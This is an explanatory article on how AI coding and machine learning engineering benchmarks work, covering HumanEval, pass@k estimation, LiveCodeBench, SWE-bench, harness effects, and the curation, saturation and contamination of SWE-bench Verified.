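# Evaluations of AI coding and machine learning engineering, 2021 to 2026

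## How coding evaluations work, and the path from 2021 to 2026

AI coding evaluations give an AI system a programming task and score the result. Nearly all these systems are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and can then write both. Most evaluations are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare several systems on the same work. In 2021 the usual task was to write a single function, a few lines long, in the programming language Python. By 2024 AI systems were fixing bugs in large existing programs, and researchers had also begun to test machine learning engineering, which involves preparing data, training models and running experiments to improve them. Software companies use the scores to choose between coding tools. AI laboratories and outside evaluators also use them to judge how close AI is to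 doing the research that produces new AI.

### One bug, from report to score

Every coding evaluation has a task, an environment where the work happens, a harness that connects the model to that environment, and a grader. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs that OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 tasks. One is to fix a small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites.

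The task is the text of a bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse pointed out that Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. Django checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break, so these names passed the check. Grosse suggested a stricter pattern, starting with `\A` and ending with `\Z`. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, defend such tasks, which may seem to give the answer away, because suggested fixes are common in real bug reports.

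The environment is a copy of Django as it stood just before the repair, with a suitable version of Python, inside a container (a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine). The container also protects the machine, since model-written code can do damage when it runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment built to stop programs from altering the host computer or sending data out of it. A badly prepared environment distorts the score. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that some valid repairs failed the original SWE-bench for this reason. The research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

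A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, prompts and limits (many engineers say "scaffold"). For the Django bug, the model might request a search for the name of the validator. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines, and the model then asks to open the file, changes the pattern, perhaps tries it out, and submits. A model that works in a loop like this is an agent. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, ran the first tests on the benchmark without a loop. They pasted a selection of files into one long prompt and had the model write out its changes. Scores depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% across harnesses. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

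The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The grader applies the patch and runs hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and must still pass, which guards against fixes that break something else. A later copy of Django's own tests, in Debian's *test_validators.py*, includes the username "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, which both username validators must reject. The same file has tests unrelated to the bug, such as one that checks that Django rejects "godzilla" as too common a password.

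The gold patch, the original human-written repair, changed `$` to `\Z` in two places and left the start of the pattern alone. Grosse's version with `\A` would work equally well, because the two openings behave identically here and the tests check behaviour rather than wording. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, in which case it adds 0.2 percentage points to the agent's score on the 500 tasks, with no partial credit. The fix is very small compared with the gold patches in the original SWE-bench, which average about 33 changed lines in projects that average 438,000 lines.

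Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes three kinds of grader: code (including tests), models and people. Code is inexpensive and gives repeatable results, but it can reject valid work that its author did not foresee. A model can judge qualities like readability by applying a written list of criteria, a method called rubric grading, though someone has to compare its verdicts with those of experts. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Even a simple automatic grader can make serious errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effects of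 the repairs and the new harness.

### Saturation, contamination and the noise ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. If the five best systems score between 94% and 95% on 500 tasks, first and fifth differ by only five tasks, which could be due to luck. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument because it distinguishes well only within a certain range of ability.

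Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) quantified this idea in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error (its expected size from chance alone) to get R, and define a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more bunching. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of tasks. With 500 tasks, best and fifth-best scores of 95% and 94% give an index of about 0.98, while 95% and 80% give about 0.09. They acknowledge that five weak systems stuck around 10% would also look bunched. They call that case stagnation, and reserve saturation for bunching near the ceiling. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Keeping test data private did not seem to reduce bunching,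 but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. A model that can solve 60 of 100 tasks on its own and has memorized the answers to another 20 will score 80%. In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to so many existing ones. The Django bug, however, was already public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the gold patch when given little more than the task's identification number. This does not prove that the model needed its memory to fix the bug, especially since the repair was only two lines long and the report contained the fix. Memorization helps most when the hidden tests depend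 on a detail missing from the task description.

Such tasks also create a noise ceiling, the highest score an honest solver could expect on a benchmark that contains faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full 500, which puts the ceiling near 84%. The true ceiling could be lower, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The estimate could also change again. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

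Scores can rise above the ceiling set by a benchmark's faults. A co-creator of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, argued in an essay on an NYU website that gains beyond the ceiling mostly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Contamination can also push scores past it, and OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. Even a few faults can change rankings. In a school mathematics benchmark with an error rate of at most 5%, corrections moved one model from third-lowest to second place, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*.

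### Two ways a benchmark ends

Some benchmarks become too easy. The standard example is HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written problems. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on it rose from single digits to over 95%. Other benchmarks fall out of use because people stop trusting the scores, which can happen while the best scores are still below the maximum.

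Saturation and contamination are easy to confuse. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was nearing saturation, with the best models above 80%. In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, saying that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the answers. Both descriptions fit a top score of 80.9% and a ceiling near 84%. But the two problems have different consequences. Old scores on a benchmark that has become too easy are still good evidence of what older systems could do, and developers can still use the tasks to check that new versions have not got worse. Faulty tasks also do limited harm, mostly at the top of the scale. Contamination is worse because it can raise a score anywhere on the scale, and by a different amount for each model.

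OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If all of those faults had blocked correct answers, the highest possible score would have been around 70%, which models had already exceeded. But some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes.

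### The path from 2021 to 2026

Tasks grew from single functions to whole repositories (all of a project's files and their history) and then to research. DS-1000 applied automatic testing to data science in 2022. In October 2023 SWE-bench introduced tasks that involve repairing real projects, and MLAgentBench had agents run machine learning experiments. A year later, MLE-bench used competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and RE-Bench, from the non-profit evaluator METR, used research engineering problems. In 2025 METR began to express results as a time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. PaperBench, in which agents replicate published papers, followed that spring.

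By 2026, much of the effort had gone into checking the graders themselves. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed the automatic grader.

| Date | Evaluation | Builder | Kind of task | Kind of grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | HumanEval | OpenAI | Write one Python function | Unit tests |
| November 2022 | DS-1000 | University of Hong Kong and partners | Short data-science problems | Automatic tests and checks on the code |
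| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Princeton and the University of Chicago | Resolve a reported issue in a real project | Hidden tests from the project |
| October 2023 | MLAgentBench | Stanford | Run machine learning experiments | Measured improvement over a starting point |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI with the makers of SWE-bench | 500 issues screened by developers | Hidden tests from the project |
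| October 2024 | MLE-bench | OpenAI | Enter past Kaggle competitions | Score set against the human leaderboard |
| November 2024 | RE-Bench | METR | Open-ended research engineering | Score set against that of human experts |
| March 2025 | Time horizon | METR | Software tasks of widely varying length | Mostly automatic scoring, converted to human working time |
| April 2025 | PaperBench | OpenAI | Replicate machine learning papers | A model applying a rubric |
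| September 2025 | SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | Longer changes to public and private projects | Hidden tests |
| March 2026 | Maintainer review of SWE-bench patches | METR | Patches that passed the automatic grader | Project maintainers |
| 2026 | Audit of SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | Check the benchmark's own tasks | AI agents and software engineers |

The groups that build coding evaluations want different things from them. University researchers look for problems that defeat current models but are easy to mark, and Jimenez and colleagues hoped their benchmark would help shape future models. AI laboratories want scores they can use to guide training and promote new models, but they also test for danger. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified partly to track whether its models could act on their own in risky ways. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI try to provide independent measurements,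 and METR in particular wants to know how much research AI could do without people. For data companies such as Scale AI, which sell training material to AI developers, a respected benchmark is also good advertising. Companies that make coding tools mainly want to confirm progress and catch anything a new version has broken, as Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published by Communications of the ACM, Google engineer Satish Chandra argues that machine learning researchers prefer large, automatically scored tests that show steady improvement, while product teams need small ones close to what their users do, and that neither kind serves the other group well.

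The following sections group evaluations by the kind of evidence they provide, rather than by builder or strictly by date, because each kind can show different things. A passing unit test shows that code behaves correctly on the inputs tested, but only a human reviewer can judge whether a maintainer would want the code in the project. A competition score ranks an agent among human entrants. Finding out how long the same work would take a person requires timing people as they do it.

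## Unit tests on single functions

In the simplest coding evaluations, a model reads a short description and writes one function or a small program. The grader runs the code on several inputs and checks each result against the right answer. Programmers call each check a unit test. Three benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2021, and one, HumanEval, became the standard measure of how well AI could program. By 2025 the best models had almost reached its maximum score, but only partly because they had become better at programming.

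### Running code instead of comparing text

Earlier researchers mostly scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BLEU suits code less well than translation, where a text with one odd word is still mostly right. One wrong character can break a program, and two correct programs can look completely different.

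Chen and colleagues, who built HumanEval at OpenAI, computed BLEU scores for right and wrong programs on the same tasks. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that a wrong program often scored higher than a right one. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU could rise as performance fell. Their best model's BLEU score rose from 27.1 on the easiest problems to 29.3 on the hardest, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to zero. Both groups therefore evaluated programs by running them. Chen and colleagues added that developers already rely on tests when deciding whether to accept new code.

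### The 2021 benchmarks

APPS came first, in May 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley and two other universities, collected 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete. They split the problems evenly between training and testing, and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. The descriptions are long, averaging 293 words. For some problems the model completes a function from starter code, and for others it writes a whole program that reads input and prints an answer.

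The first scores were very low. The best model, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, even after training on the other half of APPS. GPT-3, given only two worked examples, solved three of the 5,000 test problems. About 59% of its answers to introductory problems contained syntax errors, so they could not run. Because so few programs passed every test, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of tests passed, which was about 15% for GPT-Neo on introductory problems. Chen and colleagues dropped this partial credit and counted only programs that passed every test.

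HumanEval followed in July 2021. Each of its 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a note inside the code that explains what the function should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and the grader runs an average of 7.7 tests on it. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, got this right in 17% of attempts. Its success rate was 90% on a function that adds one to every number in a list and 0.5% on one that decodes a simple cipher. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none.

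A month later Google researchers published MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). They asked workers with basic knowledge of Python to write 974 problems, each with a solution and three tests. The descriptions are usually one sentence long. One problem is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (twice 37 is 74).

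All three tests appear in the prompt, so a model could cheat with code that returns only the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues ran the generated programs on extra tests and found that they only occasionally failed. The wording of the problems mattered more. After the team checked and edited 100 problems by hand, the share solved rose from 63% to 79%.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. Google's largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP, but Austin and colleagues gave it 80 attempts per problem, so that score isn't comparable to Codex's 28.8%. To compare such results, researchers need to fix the number of attempts and reliably estimate the score for that number.

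### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of programs. If they generate only k programs per problem and check whether any pass, the result for each problem depends heavily on chance.

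Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of programs, n, and counted how many passed, c. They then worked out how often a random choice of k of those programs would include at least one that passed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k programs from n. A choice with no passing program must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such choices. Dividing gives the share of choices that fail completely, and subtracting from 1 gives the estimator:

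pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs failed, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. Any k of the n programs are k independent attempts, so the chance that they all fail is exactly (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible choices of k programs in which every program fails. Every choice has the same chance of this, so the expected share is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove this with algebra. The number of passes c follows a binomial distribution, and because C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), the sum over all values of c reduces to (1 − p)^k.

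For example, suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the ordinary pass rate. Pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Putting the observed pass rate into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. This estimate is too low on average because it allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once. The error shrinks as n grows, so a team that used this shortcut could make its model look better by generating more programs. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem, with k no higher than 100. The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for all its problems.

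A high pass@k shows that the model can produce a passing program within k attempts, but not that the model or its user could tell which program that is. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the model solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from extra attempts depended on using the tests to choose.

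Pass@k also depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems and on how random its output is. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. If it solves every problem half the time, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@5 is about 97%. Chen and colleagues found that making the model's output more random lowered pass@1 but raised pass@100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

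### CodeContests and limited submissions

Programming contests discourage guessing by penalizing wrong submissions. DeepMind built a similar limit into CodeContests, a benchmark of problems from the contest site Codeforces. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) let a system generate any number of programs but submit only ten per problem, chosen without seeing the hidden tests. Their system, AlphaCode, could generate millions of programs for one problem. It discarded about 99% of them for failing the examples in the problem description, grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups. It solved 34.2% of the problems.

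Li and colleagues also split the training and test data by date. All of AlphaCode's training data was public by 14 July 2021, and the 165 test problems appeared after 21 September, so AlphaCode could not have memorized their solutions.

### Why HumanEval stopped being useful

GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval in 2023. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming research, reports that the best models had reached 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP by 2024 or 2025, and that most of the remaining errors came from faults in the benchmarks. Three problems had made the scores less informative.

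HumanEval's tasks were easy. Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student finishing an introductory course should be able to solve more of them than Codex did. A high score was impressive in 2021 because models were weak. Once models improved, the benchmark had no harder problems to separate them, though this alone would not have made any score wrong.

The benchmarks also had too few tests to catch many incorrect programs, which inflated scores. For each of several benchmarks, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem. They found that 30% of these programs were incorrect on HumanEval and 60% on APPS. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported an error rate below 1% for APPS problems with only two tests, but they divided by nearly all such problems, including the hundreds that their model had failed. The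 model had passed only 12 of them, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. For CodeContests, DeepMind generated about 190 extra tests per problem and dropped problems with too few tests, which cut the error rate from 62% to 4%. Even then, 46% of the passing programs were either wrong or too slow for a real contest.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) repaired HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. In one problem, a function must return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake because their small examples happened to come out in the right order.

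EvalPlus had ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggest about 30 difficult inputs for each problem. It then made many more by altering these automatically, for instance by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. It graded each program by comparing the program's output with the reference solution's on every input. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that 20 of its 145 apparently correct solutions were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 28.9%, is relative to the original score, not in percentage points, and comes from a case with 100 attempts per problem.

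The new tests also changed rankings. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues then selected about 16 tests per problem that caught nearly as many errors as the full set, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set. They also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One that was meant to check dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets.

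The effect of leaked solutions is harder to measure. OpenAI's hand-written problems were new in 2021, but the team then published them online. The evidence that this affected scores is indirect. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) compared models on the repaired HumanEval and on easy problems from recent programming contests. Many models did about equally well on both. Another group, mostly open models with extra training, did much better on HumanEval, and one small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on it and 26.3% on the contest problems. Its developers may have trained it on HumanEval's solutions, or just on large numbers of similar exercises. In either case, its HumanEval score poorly predicted its performance on other problems.

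### Dating problems against the training cutoff

More tests don't help when a benchmark's problems have leaked into a model's training data, because a memorized correct solution passes all of them. Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench to address this, and designed it so that they could keep adding new contest problems. Each problem has a publication date, so evaluators can limit scoring to problems published after the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. They can also compare the model's results on problems from before and after the cutoff. A sudden drop suggests that the model had seen the older problems. When a developer had not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date.

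By May 2024, LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, the oldest from May 2023, with about 17 tests each. A DeepSeek model released in September 2023 solved around 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff.

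Other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no comparable drop on the same problems, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the DeepSeek model's drop. Its results on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode solutions. The monthly figures are rough, however, because the benchmark had only about 18 LeetCode problems per month.

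This protection lasts only until models with later cutoffs appear. CodeContests gave a clean test of AlphaCode, but *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's problems predate the cutoffs of the current models it studied, so their scores mix reasoning with recall. The same has happened to LiveCodeBench. Developers still report scores on its sixth version, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, used 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025, all of which predate a 2026 cutoff. The last public problem set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, covers July to September 2025. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, testing 2026 models cleanly would require applying LiveCodeBench Pro's method to newer contests.

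LiveCodeBench is also saturated. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and published its final ranking, dated 1 September, in *LiveCodeBench* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 90.52%, and more than 30 models were within about five points of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 86.61%, ahead of the company's newer and much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.60%. Models were near-perfect on the easy problems, and most of the differences in score came from the hard ones.

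### Library calls

Everyday programming relies much more than contest problems do on libraries, which are ready-made collections of code for jobs such as drawing charts or handling dates. DS-1000 tested library use in data science in 2022, and BigCodeBench, released in June 2024, covers a wider range. In each of its 1,140 tasks, the model writes one Python function that has to call existing libraries correctly. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) counts 139 libraries across the benchmark and an average of 2.8 per task. Each task has one version with a detailed docstring and another with only brief instructions, closer to what a user might type. A harder subset contains about 150 tasks.

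BigCodeBench has lasted better than LiveCodeBench. *Vibe Coding*, published in August 2026, describes model scores as still far below the human baseline of 97%. Leaks are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would push scores up, but some of it may come from the tasks. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* found that the reference solutions often contain details that a program needs to pass the tests but that the descriptions leave out, such as how to set a library function's options. A model can therefore write reasonable code and still fail. Rising scores will also need careful interpretation, because BigCodeBench's tasks are fixed and public, and its leaderboard leaves it to developers to keep the tasks out of training data.

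### What a self-contained function leaves out

A model can do well on short functions and still struggle with longer work. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by joining simple instructions, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character. Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added instruction, although a person who can carry out two such steps can usually carry out ten. A later benchmark, ClassEval, tested models on writing whole classes, which are groups of functions that share data. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that all 11 models in the ClassEval study did much worse on these than on single functions.

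Most professional programming also involves changing existing software. A programmer has to find the code responsible for a problem, learn how other parts depend on it, and change it without breaking them. When a model writes a new function in an empty file, there is no other code to break. The function's description also specifies what to write and usually where to start, while a bug report may mention only a symptom. The Django username repair took two small edits, but an agent first had to find the right lines in a large project. SWE-bench tests repairs of this kind.

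## Issues from real repositories: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench are problems that programmers had already solved. Jimenez and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, took them from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, which is a short public report. A developer may respond with a pull request, which is a proposed code change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept, or merge, it. Good pull requests include tests that show the change works. An issue and a merged pull request with tests are enough to make a benchmark task, because the issue describes the problem, the developer's code is a known solution, and the tests can check other solutions.

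### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues looked for projects among the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, because popular projects tend to have better tests and documentation. The 12 they chose had 93,139 pull requests. The first filter kept pull requests that had been merged, mentioned resolving an issue (with a phrase like "fixes #24"), and changed at least one test file. This left 11,407.

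The second filter involved running the code. Old versions of a project often need old versions of Python and other libraries, so the researchers set up an environment by hand for each release. They ran each pull request's tests without the developer's fix and then with it, and kept a task only if everything installed properly and at least one test changed from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests used a function or class that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Only one candidate in five passed, which left 2,294 tasks. Of these, 850 came from Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller web framework.

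To turn a pull request into a task, the team used changes to files with a word like "test" in their path as the hidden tests and the remaining changes as the gold patch. The hidden tests include fail-to-pass tests, which should change from failing to passing, and pass-to-pass tests, which must keep passing. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

In one experiment with Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, 136 patches passed every fail-to-pass test, but 26 of these broke something else and failed the pass-to-pass tests. These tests can still miss breakage because the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing patches failed other tests from the same project.

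### A failed repair and a clumsy one

One task comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. A user reported that Astropy could not read some files in QDP, a plain-text format. Astropy required commands in capitals, such as `READ SERR 1 2`, and stopped with an error at `read serr 1 2`. QDP's own software accepts both, and people often type these files by hand. The report included a two-line file that caused the error.

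Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the report and the code file that needed changing. It found the pattern Astropy used to recognize the commands, `READ [TS]ERR(\s+[0-9]+)+`, and changed its letters to lower case. The new pattern matched lower-case commands but no longer matched upper-case ones.

To grade this patch, the evaluation software restored Astropy to its state before the real fix, installed it, added the hidden tests and applied Claude 2's change. (If a patch file is slightly malformed, the software first tries to repair it.) It then ran the task's nine tests. The one fail-to-pass test failed, and the patch also broke tests that had passed before, so the task counted as unresolved. Astropy's developers had instead made the whole pattern ignore case. They also fixed a problem the bug report had not mentioned, changing a second line so that Astropy would accept "no" as well as "NO"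 for a missing value. Claude 2 could not run code in this experiment, so it could not try its patch on one file in lower case and one in capitals, which would have exposed the mistake.

Claude 2 did better on a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, where a user wanted two settings to accept 0 and 1 in place of False and True. It added comparisons for those two numbers and passed all 40 tests. The developers' fix was more general, treating any value that was not text as true or false, but both fixes receive the same grade.

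### The first scores

Jimenez and colleagues chose which files to paste into each prompt using BM25, a standard keyword-search method that finds files sharing words with the issue. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45. GPT-4 resolved none, though the team tested it on only a quarter of the tasks to save money.

Part of the problem was the search, which missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks when the prompt was medium-sized. Larger prompts included more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%, apparently because the extra code made it harder to pick out the relevant parts. The score rose to 4.8% when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the gold patch edits, and to 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that did not need changing. A real programmer wouldn't have this help. Many of Claude 2's patches were also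 malformed, and the grader could apply only 43% of those it produced in the keyword-search experiment.

### SWE-agent and the effect of the harness

The next large gain came from the harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which ran models as agents. The paper argued that language models need tools designed for them, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of SWE-bench with SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with keyword search.

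Part of this gain came from letting the model act and see the results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% with keyword search and 11.0% when it could run commands in an ordinary Linux command line. SWE-agent's special tools raised this to 18.0%. They included a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, a search command that returned at most 50 results, and an editing command that rejected changes with syntax errors and showed the model what went wrong.

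Yang and colleagues then removed or changed the tools one at a time. Without the editing command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines reduced it to 12.7%. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many text editors do, the score was 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. The model tended to look through all the matches until it ran out of money or space in its prompt. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since three percentage points on Lite is only nine tasks.

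The harness also affected which model scored higher. With keyword search, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo by 3.79% to 1.31% on the full benchmark. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo won by 12.47% to 10.46%. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent using GPT-4 Turbo, so the tools may have suited it better. Scores still differed widely between harnesses in 2025. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, another harness.

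Evaluators who want to compare models therefore use the same harness for all of them. The SWE-bench team built mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python, for this purpose. According to the SWE-bench website, it reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, so by then a strong model needed few special tools. The team does not tune the setup to raise scores, according to its leaderboard guide. The software developer Simon Willison points out that such a comparison is fair to the models but leaves out differences in harness quality, which also matter to someone choosing a coding tool.

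Epoch AI upgraded its standard harness, environments and output limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It also blocks internet access and deletes each project's history from after the issue so that agents can't look up the human solution.

### How OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made Verified

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, but it was unclear how many of the remaining tasks were solvable. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in the pull request. An agent saw only the user's question, so it had almost no chance of passing.

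OpenAI and the SWE-bench team recruited 93 developers with Python experience to look for such faults. Candidates first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution, and they could also report other major problems. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task.

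| Reason for rejection | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests might reject a valid solution | 61.1% |
| Any reason, including other major problems | 68.3% |

The first two shares add up to more than the total, so at least 31% of the tasks had both faults. The rule was deliberately strict and probably removed many sound tasks. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks. The 68.3% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share of bad tasks in SWE-bench. About 540 tasks remained. To make a set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random.

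OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified with the Agentless harness, compared with 16% of the full SWE-bench. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of tasks in the original benchmark and more than 90% in Verified. But OpenAI found that scores also rose within each difficulty level, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This would be expected if the review had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

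### What the 500 tasks contain

Most of Verified consists of small bug fixes. Brand and Denain analysed it for Epoch AI in June 2025, using the reviewers' time estimates and the number of lines changed in the gold patches.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
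| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | Not given |

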